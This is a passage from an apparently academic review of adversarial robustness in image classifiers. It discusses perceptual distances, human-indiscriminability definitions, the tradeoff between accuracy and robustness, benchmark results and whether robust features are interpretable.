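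Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, found the same weakness in DreamSim. They perturbed photographs so slightly that the new versions look identical to the originals, but DreamSim's distances between the two were as large as its distances between pictures of quite different scenes.

Such errors can make a classifier look more robust than it is. If an invisible perturbation has a large LPIPS distance, it falls outside the limit, so a test doesn't count any mistake it causes. The opposite error, a small distance for a visible change, could penalise a classifier for correctly changing its answer. Muthukumar and colleagues cite the vulnerability of these distances as a reason to measure threat without a neural network.

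One remedy is to make the distance itself robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains LPIPS adversarially, which improves robustness in tests but provides no guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues built a distance with a guarantee, using a network whose output never moves further than its input in ℓ2 distance. They then scale the outputs to length 1, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes the distance to any other image by at most ε.

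They also derive how large a perturbation must be to reverse a comparison. Suppose one image is closer to a reference than another by 0.1, and the network's outputs for these two images are 0.5 apart. No perturbation of the reference with an ℓ2 length below 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 can reverse their order. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.0005. The guarantee is also measured in pixel distance, which LPIPS and DreamSim were meant to replace.

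Small steps in these distances may also add up to less than the direct distance. DreamSim measures one minus the cosine of an angle, so a turn of 10 degrees has a length of about 0.015. Eighteen such turns in the same direction add up to 0.27, but the direct distance between the start and the finish is 2, because they point in opposite directions. The version of LPIPS that Laidlaw and colleagues use doesn't have this problem, because it is an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of activations.

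### Whether an observer can tell two inputs apart

Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* defines robustness without a numerical distance. It uses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's definition of indiscriminability, under which a person cannot discriminate between two inputs at a given time if they cannot then activate the knowledge that the inputs are distinct. Kamberov calls a different input that a person cannot tell apart from x a Doppelgänger of x. A classifier is robust by this definition if it never gives different labels to an input and any of its Doppelgängers.

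He illustrates this with two cat pictures that most people cannot tell apart, although a network labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian". He contrasts these with a photograph of a Labrador that a standard attack altered so that a network would label it "Weimaraner". People can easily see the difference between the original photograph and the altered one, so his definition does not require a classifier to give them the same label.

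Like the prediction-change definition of an attack, this definition ignores whether outputs are correct, so a program that gives every input the same label counts as robust. To exclude such programs, Kamberov asks under what conditions a classifier can be robust while using each of its labels at least once.

Suppose x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is a chain of Doppelgängers, meaning that a person cannot tell any input in it from the next. A robust classifier must give each input the same label as the next, so the whole chain gets one label. If we group together all inputs that such chains connect, a robust classifier must give every input in a group the same label. A robust classifier that uses m labels therefore exists exactly when there are at least m groups. With three groups, for example, a robust classifier can divide the inputs into two classes in three ways, but it cannot use four labels.

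Kamberov (2024) applies the idea to features in *Golyadkin's Torment*, an earlier and longer report. A feature of an input is robust if all the input's Doppelgängers share it, and adversarial if at least one lacks it. This classification uses neither labels nor a perturbation limit, and the same feature can be robust for one input and adversarial for another. For example, suppose a person notices brightness differences only of 10% or more. Then "brighter than 10 units" is a robust feature of a light at 50 units, but an adversarial feature of a light at 10.5 units, because a light at 9.9 units looks the same as one at 10.5.

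### Why "looks the same" does not carry along a chain

If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. "Looks the same as" need not work this way, because differences too small to notice can add up to an obvious one.

Kamberov's example uses Weber's law, an approximate rule in psychology that the smallest noticeable change in a quantity is a fixed proportion of its size. Suppose the proportion is 10% for the brightness of a light. A light of 1 unit then looks the same as one of 1.09, which looks the same as one of 1.19. Eight such steps of about 9% lead from 1 unit to a light of 2 units, which is visibly brighter than the first. Similar steps connect all the brightnesses in the range, so they all belong to one group. A classifier that uses both "dim" and "bright" cannot be robust in Kamberov's sense, because it has to switch labels between two lights that look the same.

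The usual assumption that an invisible perturbation preserves the true class can also fail. Suppose a light counts as bright if a meter reads more than 10 units. Lights of 9.9 and 10.1 look the same but belong to different classes. A perfectly accurate classifier must separate them, so it cannot be robust to invisible perturbations. Kamberov would call this classification problem not well defined. It does have a definition, because the meter reading determines the class of every light, but a person cannot apply that definition by eye.

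The same difficulty affects photographs if every possible image counts as an input. A picture of a frog can be turned into a picture of a ship in at most 255 steps by moving each pixel value up to 1/255 closer to its target at each step. If nobody can see any single step, the chain joins the two pictures. Every image then belongs to the same group, so even a person who sorts images into frogs and ships is not robust under Kamberov's definition. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 has the same consequence, since at most 32 steps of that size connect any two images.

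Definitions based on robust accuracy avoid this problem because they measure the share of inputs that are robust instead of requiring robustness everywhere. Suppose lights are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 units. A classifier that changes its label at 10 units is then vulnerable only for lights between about 9.1 and 11 units, which are 4.1% of the total. Kamberov uses the size of this vulnerable region as an upper bound on how often an attack can succeed.

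Allowing only realistic inputs may also break the chains, because a blend of a frog and a ship is not an ordinary photograph. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or about 54/255, so no chain of 8/255 steps through those images can join two classes. A larger collection might contain closer pairs.

Changing the meaning of "looks the same" is less successful. If any two inputs connected by a chain count as looking the same, then every light in the example looks the same as every other. A stricter rule would count two lights as the same only if they match exactly the same other lights. Under that rule, even lights of 1 and 1.05 units differ, since a light of 1.12 matches the second but not the first. This relation carries along a chain, but only because each light then matches nothing but itself, so every classifier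 counts as robust.

Kamberov also uses the chains to define a distance between two inputs, s/(1 + s), where s is the fewest steps between them. The distance is 1/2 for two lights that look the same, and 8/9 for lights of 1 and 2 units. His definition of robustness amounts to a limit of one step. A step grows with the light, from 0.1 units at a brightness of 1 to 10 units at a brightness of 100, whereas a fixed limit on the change in brightness stays the same.

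### Which observer, and under what conditions

A definition based on what people notice measures agreement with particular observers in a particular setting. In the two-feature example, the limit on changes in B would be 0.05 for an observer who notices anything larger and 0.5 for a less sensitive one. A classifier that uses the sign of B would then have a robust accuracy of 93.3% for the first observer and 0.1% for the second.

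Kamberov includes this dependence in his definition, which refers to a subject, a time and a context. Attention is part of the context, since he counts two images as indiscriminable if they differ only in regions that the person does not attend to, even if the difference is large. If a hurried doctor overlooks a small tumour that someone has added to a scan, a robust classifier would have to give the scan the same label as it did without the tumour.

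Human judgements remove one source of arbitrariness, the choice of how to store an image. Observers see only the displayed picture, so storing the logarithm of each brightness value does not affect their judgements as long as the screen shows the same image. LPIPS has the same property if an engineer converts the logarithms back to brightness values before running its network. Human judgements still depend on the screen, the viewing distance and the time allowed.

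This kind of robustness is the right aim when the people whose judgements define it are the ones who use the images. Ghildyal and Liu give the example of someone who uploads a copyrighted picture with an invisible perturbation so that an automatic search will not find it. The copy is as good as the original because viewers see no difference, so their perception determines which changes the search should ignore. A researcher can then choose observers who resemble the actual audience and test them under similar viewing conditions.

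Human perception is a poor standard of similarity for some data. Satellite images may record infrared light, which people can see only after someone assigns visible colours to it, and the choice of colours can make the same change obvious or invisible. In a table of loan applications, anyone who can read the figures can tell an income of 30,000 from one of 30,001, so no record has a Doppelgänger. Every classifier is then robust in Kamberov's sense, including one that approves the first applicant and rejects the second.

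LPIPS and DreamSim do not apply to such records either, because they need networks trained on images. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that Projected Displacement does not need such a network and works for any classification task. A bank could ask its loan officers how large a difference in income should affect a decision, but their answers would concern lending policy, so a test of visual perception could not check them.

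## The cost in accuracy, and whether the limit causes it

Networks trained to withstand perturbations usually make more mistakes on unmodified images than ordinary networks do. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this loss on CIFAR-10 by training one network design against ℓ∞ perturbations of different sizes:

| Training limit | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack at that limit |
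|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The ordinary network scored below 1% under attack at all three limits. On MNIST, robustness did not reduce accuracy at a limit of 0.1 but reduced it by about two percentage points at 0.3.

The loss of accuracy matters because most inputs reach a classifier unaltered. As Yang and colleagues point out, a self-driving car mostly encounters ordinary street signs. Given the figures above, the network trained at 8/255 would make fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if attackers perturbed more than about 23% of images.

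The limit itself could cause the loss in accuracy, if no classifier can be both accurate and robust within it. Too few training images or flaws in the training method could also cause it.

### A task with an unavoidable conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the limit causes the loss of accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. All the features are independent given the label.

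Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This changes the features' means to −0.03y, and the sign of their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, and the same limit is far too small to reverse it, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

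The theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier has a standard error rate of e, then at any ℓ∞ limit of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p).

When p is 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof relies on the attack changing the distribution of the weak features from that of the true class to exactly that of the wrong class. The first feature still points to the true class with probability p, so its probability of agreeing with the weak features falls from p to 1 − p.

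Let u be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs where the first feature and the weak features agree, and v its error rate where they disagree. The classifier responds to each kind of input in the same way after the attack, but the correct label is now the opposite one, so its former errors become correct answers. Therefore

standard error rate = pu + (1 − p)v,

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)u + pv.

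Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives p²u/(1 − p) + pv. This is at least as large as the second line, because p is at least one half. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under this one attack, so the bound follows.

To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier has to follow the weak features on some of the 5% of inputs where the first feature is wrong. Under attack, the weak features and the first feature point to different labels on 95% of inputs, and following the weak features on those inputs gives the wrong answer.

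More data would not help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. However, making a classifier robust on this task reduces its standard accuracy by at most 1 − p. If p were 0.999, a classifier with 99.99% standard accuracy would have a robust accuracy of at most 10%, but giving up less than 0.1 percentage points of standard accuracy would raise that to 99.9%. The theorem shows that a severe conflict between the two is possible, but it does not estimate the loss on real images.

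### The conflict depends on the distance

The example with features A and B contains a similar conflict. Consider rules that answer with the sign of A + cB, where c is the weight on B relative to A. The sign of A has c = 0, and the most accurate rule, the sign of S, has c = 80:

| Relative weight on B | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 | Robust accuracy, data-scaled limit of 0.5 |
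|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 89.3% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 54.8% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 28.8% | 90.1% |
| 80 | 98.7% | 1.1% | 95.9% |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, every increase in standard accuracy reduces robust accuracy. Under the data-scaled limit, which uses the spread within each class, the two accuracies rise together and the same combination is best for both. The data and the rules are identical in the two columns, so the conflict comes from the choice of distance.

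Data-scaled distance doesn't remove every conflict between accuracy and robustness. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack on the weak features has a data-scaled length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, while moving the first feature to zero takes only about 2.3. At a data-scaled limit of 1, the average of the weak features has a robust accuracy of 97.7%, so it is both more accurate and more robust than the first feature. At a limit of 2, its robust accuracy falls to 84.1%, while the first feature's stays at 95%, so the first feature is again more robust but less accurate. The guarantee for linear rules doesn't cover this task because it applied to Gaussian features, and the first feature takes only two values.

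### Whether real classes overlap

Yang and colleagues reply that image datasets do not resemble this task. In the task, the first feature is sometimes wrong and the bell curves of the weak features overlap, so no gap separates the two classes. The bound also applies only if the limit is at least the full distance between a weak feature's class means. In the image datasets they measured, the usual limits are less than half the smallest distance between classes. They conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy, and that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

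Measured distances between samples cannot prove this, since randomly labelled images can also be well separated. The training results of Yang and colleagues are more direct evidence. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images when they were unmodified and 93.5% under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could be both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but it was much less so on new ones.

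Dropout is a standard method that switches off random units during training to reduce a network's reliance on quirks of the training set. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a separate penalty when a perturbation changes the network's output. On SVHN, adding dropout to one TRADES network raised its standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The limit and the training images were the same, so the original training method must have caused at least that much of the loss in accuracy.

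Dropout did not close the gap. An ordinary SVHN network with dropout scored 96.7%, still 2.6 points ahead. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the standard accuracy of ordinary adversarial training by 1.7 points but left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested these networks with a fairly short attack of ten steps, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

### How much of the loss comes from limited data

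Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that human vision shows that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. If people cannot see the allowed perturbations, then a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some image collections, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision would show that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, but would not show that it is compatible with the highest accuracy possible.

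Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy by less as they added labelled images. To explain why, they showed that extra data, even when correctly labelled, can make a classifier less accurate when it has few training examples.

Suppose a program must learn to predict u + 2w from three inputs, u, v and w. It chooses the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit its training examples exactly. Its only example has u = v = 0 and w = 1, so it learns the weights 0, 0 and 2. An engineer then adds a correctly labelled example with u = v = 1 and w = 0, for which the answer is 1. The learned weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

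The weight on u is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on v is further from its true value of 0. If u and v vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra examples of this kind never increase the error when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The harm arises because the program favours a small ℓ2 length, which does not match the way the data vary. The loss is temporary, since a third example that determined the weight on u would eliminate the error.

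Their remedy is robust self-training. An engineer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label a large number of unlabelled ones, and then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. For linear prediction without errors in the labels, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this gives a standard error no higher than that of ordinary training, and a robust error equal to the standard error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a limit of 8/255:

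| Training | Unlabelled images added | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies for both robust methods. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same images. In that comparison, the accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. Limited data therefore explains a substantial part of the loss, but this experiment does not show that it explains all of it.

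The loss in accuracy also depends on which perturbations the researcher allows. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees, standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

Tsipras and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect of more data. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few MNIST training images, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Both findings can be true if the loss of accuracy first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Min and others in which this happens for small perturbations, and the loss disappears with unlimited data. When perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains however much data there is.

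### Limits that reach another class

If an allowed perturbation changes what an image shows, a classifier that still gives the same label is wrong about the new image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that MNIST networks trained to resist small perturbations did worse than other networks on changes that alter the digit.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tested this with human labels. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change of class when at least 70% of the people agreed on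 a new label:

| ℓ∞ limit | Changed class, automatic alterations | Changed class, alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the participants gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, so the changes of class were not due to careless answers.

The next test used a network mathematically proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, which is often false.

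Networks without any defence did better on these images, though not well. On the automatically altered digits that changed class at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. These percentages are rough because there were only about 21 such images. More generally, networks trained with larger perturbations agreed with people less often on images like these, which supports the conclusion. This was true even for training limits below 0.1, so a cautious limit reduces the problem but does not remove it.

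These results also show a weakness in choosing a limit from a dataset's separation. By that measure, a limit of 0.3 looks safe on MNIST, but people saw a different digit in about a fifth of the automatically altered images at that limit. MNIST contains centred and tidied digits, and doesn't include the altered images, even though people can label them.

A network can do well on such a collection by using features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and perturbations of 0.4 do not remove that information, but a person would not identify an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks' labels match people's more often, although networks trained at large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

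A better distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original problem. If a distance always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class, an engineer could store one example of each class and label any new image by its nearest example, without error.

The constructed task of Tsipras and colleagues raises the same difficulty. With the numbers above, the opposite label is more likely for over 99% of the attacked inputs. A classifier that changes its answer on these inputs is then mistaken only if the original label still holds, as it does when someone has tampered with sensor readings.

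The dangerous range of perturbation sizes is less precisely known for colour photographs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* cites work in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and other work in which perturbations of 32/255 could blend one class into another. On ImageNet, 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. These sizes are two to four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

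Robust accuracy falls sharply over the same range. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 scored 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Always giving the same answer would score 10%.

### Current results and the effect of scale

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and ranks them by robust accuracy. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, posted by the security researcher Carlini, the top network had a standard accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07% at a limit of 8/255. Its training data included 50 million synthetic images, 1,000 times as many as in the original training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network in first place, a large WideResNet-94-16, so its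 robust accuracy must be above 71.07%.

At the same limit, the corresponding figures for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network were 87.3% and about 46%. Robust networks have since come close to ordinary networks in standard accuracy. For comparison, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* uses an ordinary network with a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. A fair estimate of the remaining loss of accuracy would compare networks of the same design trained on the same images. *VanillaBench* (2026) matches designs in this way for 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 30 robust ImageNet networks.

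Larger networks modestly improve both standard and robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists two CIFAR-10 networks from the same 2021 project in a March 2026 snapshot of RobustBench. The 28-layer network has 87.50% standard accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy, while the wider, 70-layer network has 88.74% and 66.10%. Muthukumar and colleagues judge that progress on RobustBench has levelled off, and that more data, larger networks and more computing power may not be enough to close the gap. They also say that perfect robust accuracy under a pixel limit may be neither achievable nor desirable.

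ImageNet results vary greatly with the limit and the number of classes. On the nine-class subset, with a limit of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), Yang and colleagues report that adversarial training gives a standard accuracy of 90.3% and an accuracy of 82.3% under attack, while ordinary training gives a standard accuracy of 93.5%. RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255 for all 1,000 classes. At a limit of 16/255, the best of the six leaderboard networks that Muthukumar and colleagues tested scored 25%.

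### Separating the causes

If better data or training reduces a loss in accuracy while the limit stays fixed, the limit cannot have caused the part that was removed. On CIFAR-10, the limit has stayed at 8/255 since 2017, while standard accuracy has risen by about 6 percentage points and accuracy under attack by about 25. The gain under attack may be an underestimate, because the 2017 figure comes from an older and possibly weaker attack.

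The effects of data and training are harder to separate, because new methods often use new images too. The experiment with robust self-training comes close to isolating the effect of the data. With the same network design, limit and adversarial training method, adding unlabelled images raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and accuracy under attack by 12.7 points. Replacing adversarial training with TRADES on those images raised accuracy under attack by another 4.6 points but lowered standard accuracy by 2.1 points.

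However, networks with similar robustness can lose different amounts of standard accuracy. *Auto-ART* lists two networks of the same 28-layer design with robust accuracies of 63.38% and 63.89%, but standard accuracies of 87.50% and 93.69%. Most of the first network's loss in standard accuracy was therefore avoidable at that level of robustness.

The leading network in the 2024 table still has a robust accuracy 22 points below its standard accuracy, and the limit may cause part of this gap. A researcher could estimate how much by asking people to classify the perturbed images that the network gets wrong. If people also see a different class from the original, the limit is too large for that image. If they still see the original class, the error is avoidable at that limit.

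## Whether robust features are ones people can interpret

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks compensate for their lower accuracy with features that align better with human perception. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Even if people cannot interpret non-robust features, they may not be able to interpret robust ones either, so the two claims need separate tests.

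In this section, a feature is interpretable if a person can look at an input, estimate the feature's value, and say what the feature represents. Robust usefulness is defined using only a function, a distribution and a set of allowed perturbations, so a feature doesn't have to be interpretable to be robustly useful. In the two-feature example, feature A has a robust usefulness of 0.619 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, whether it records an animal's weight or the output of an unlabelled instrument.

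### Counterexamples to both claims

A robust feature need not be one that people can interpret. Suppose a program stamps a block of 64 black and white squares into the corner of every photograph of a frog or a truck, and the pattern depends on the class. A perturbation of 8/255 can only turn black into a very dark grey, so rounding each square to black or white recovers the pattern every time. A feature that outputs the class matching the pattern has a robust usefulness of 1, but the squares mean nothing to a person who doesn't know which pattern goes with which class. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

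A person could learn a simple code from a few labelled examples. But the program could also give every photograph a different pattern, chosen with a secret key so that no one without the key could tell frog patterns from truck patterns, even with labelled examples. A network would probably fail to learn this code too, but the function that decodes it still counts as a robust feature, because the definition allows any function.

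In the opposite case, a feature is meaningful but fragile. Suppose a hairline fracture shows on an X-ray as a line 6/255 darker than the surrounding bone, which a radiologist with a good screen can just make out. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can erase the line from X-rays of broken bones and draw one on X-rays of healthy bones. If the line always runs through the same place and nothing else varies, its darkness, in units of 1/255, is 6 in broken bones and 0 in healthy ones before the attack, and −2 and 8 after it. The feature's usefulness is 1 and its robust usefulness is about −1.67, so it is a useful non-robust feature that a specialist can interpret.

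Whether a meaningful detail is fragile can also depend on how distance is measured. Erasing a decimal point made of four black pixels turns a price of 1.50 into 150. In a greyscale scan, this change has an ℓ2 length of 2, within the limit of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used for ImageNet photographs. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the point stays almost black.

The "thus" in the phrase from Ilyas and colleagues needs an extra premise, that people cannot see the allowed perturbations. If x and x + δ look identical but a feature is positive for one and negative for the other, nobody can tell the feature's sign by looking. Given that premise, people cannot reliably read a non-robust feature by eye, but they may still understand it, just as they can understand a light meter that detects differences too small to see.

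*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two reasons why people might fail to recognise non-robust features: their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. Increasing the contrast could help with the first problem but not the second. The paper also describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They scored well above chance on most of the images, so they could make some sense of them.

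### Pictures made from robust networks

The first evidence that robust features are easier to interpret came from Tsipras and colleagues, who calculated how fast a network's loss changes with each pixel of an image (the gradient of the loss) and displayed the result as a picture. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed edges and other recognisable parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. The only processing was to rescale the values and clip the extremes.

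Tsipras and colleagues also perturbed images by much more than the limit used in training. The results looked like noisy versions of the original when the perturbations targeted an ordinary network, but often looked like members of another class when they targeted a robust one. The researchers judged all this by looking at the pictures, and they call the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues adjusted a source image until its last-layer activations (its representation) nearly matched those of an unrelated target image. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to build their robust dataset. With an ordinary network, the adjusted image still looked like the source, but with a robust network it came to resemble the target. This worked even when the source was random noise or the target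 belonged to a class the network had never been trained on.

They also measured how closely the representations could match when the image had to stay near the source. A small change was enough for a close match in an ordinary network, but the robust network required changes much larger than its training limit, so its stability extends beyond the perturbations used in training.

Recovering an image from its representation does not show that people can interpret the individual features. If the representation were simply the list of pixel values, the image could be recovered perfectly, but each feature would be the brightness of one pixel. In a second, more relevant experiment, Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to increase one activation as far as possible. In robust networks, increasing the same activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images. They could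 use this method to add stripes or red limbs to a photograph. Ordinary networks mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people, even with extra processing to make the pictures look more natural.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the evidence that people can interpret robust features consists mostly of visualisations, and that a proper test would need human subjects and a formal definition of alignment with people. People can easily find stripes in a picture after someone has mentioned them, so asking them to predict which new photographs will activate a feature would be a stricter test.

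### Gradient alignment in the Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues offer a mathematical account of the recognisable gradients. In their Theorem 3, they fit a Gaussian distribution to each of two classes and compare the gradient of the resulting classifier with the straight line between the class means. For the worst possible placement of the means, the angle between the gradient and this line is smaller after adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit than after ordinary training.

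If the data have only two directions of variation and the larger standard deviation is r times the smaller, the cosine of the worst angle is

2r / (r² + 1).

In the two-feature example, the standard deviations are 4 and 0.1, so their ratio r is 40 and the worst angle is 87.1 degrees. After adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the learned standard deviations are about 4.07 and 0.59, so r falls to about 6.9 and the worst angle to 73.5 degrees. For the actual means, the angle falls from 86 to 64 degrees. These figures use the same extrapolation beyond small limits as before.

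The theorem does not involve human judgement. For photographs of frogs and trucks, the line between the class means is the difference between the average frog and the average truck, a blurred picture that may not contain anything a person would look for. The angle also depends on the encoding. If someone records B in units a hundred times smaller, the means become 4 and 20 and the standard deviations 4 and 10. The angle for the ordinary classifier is then 40 degrees. This change of units improves the alignment by more than adversarial training did, without changing any of the classifier's answers.

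### Robustness to changes that leave the data

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes small changes to a photograph that stay on the data manifold, the set of realistic inputs, from those that leave it. Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if the off-manifold part of random noise accounts for little of the noise's total effect on the output.

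When the noise u is very small, it changes the output by about g · u, where g is the gradient of the output. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise contributes σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. The share is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

For example, if the output is 3a + b and real data vary only in a, the share is 1/(9 + 1) = 10%. Srinivas and colleagues use the same ratio to measure how far a gradient deviates from the manifold. For small noise, a network is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradients lie close to the manifold.

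Srinivas and colleagues also suggest why robust training would produce this property. Many robust training methods penalise long gradients in every direction. Shortening the part of the gradient along the manifold makes it harder for the classifier to tell real images apart, so the need for accuracy on the training data limits how much that part can shrink. No such limit applies to the off-manifold part. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training works this way.

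To connect the gradients with human perception, they divide an image into a signal, which helps predict the label, and a distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie in the signal, and hypothesize that gradients align with human perception exactly when they highlight only the signal. The code in the corner is a counterexample. It predicts the label, so it belongs to the signal, and a gradient that highlighted it would count as aligned even though nobody without the key could interpret it.

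Srinivas and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the manifold for CIFAR-10 and trained classifiers with several methods and strengths. As they increased the strength, the classifiers first became more robust off the manifold, while robustness on the manifold hardly changed. With still stronger training, the classifiers also became less sensitive to changes along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply.

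One study measured how well classifiers' gradients align with human perception without asking people. It used an image generator to find the direction in which a photograph would become more typical of its class, then used LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to compare a picture of that direction with a picture of the classifier's gradient. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell, so on this measure the most robust classifier does not have the most recognisable gradients. However, Zhang and colleagues developed LPIPS on patches of photographs, so it may be less reliable for pictures of gradients.

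Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a known distractor. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. This supports the claim that robust networks respond mainly to the signal, at least when the distractor is a separate object.

Gradients on the manifold do not guarantee robustness either. In the two-feature example, inputs can occur anywhere in the plane, so every gradient lies on the manifold, including that of S. Yet S had a robust accuracy of 1.1% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. The link seems to hold better in practice for photographs. Ganz, Kawar and Elad found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022) that training classifiers to have perceptually aligned gradients made them substantially more robust.

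### Different images with the same activations

Feather and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise artificial images called model metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the method. Each metamer produced the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural image did. If the layer responded only to things that people use to recognise objects, people should be able to recognise the metamers.

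Participants sorted the metamers into 16 classes, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers remained fairly recognisable, but those from late layers looked like noise, and people classified them little better than by guessing. The pattern held for more than a dozen network designs, and a test with spoken words gave a similar result. Of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training improved recognition the most, but people still recognised the metamers less often than the networks did.

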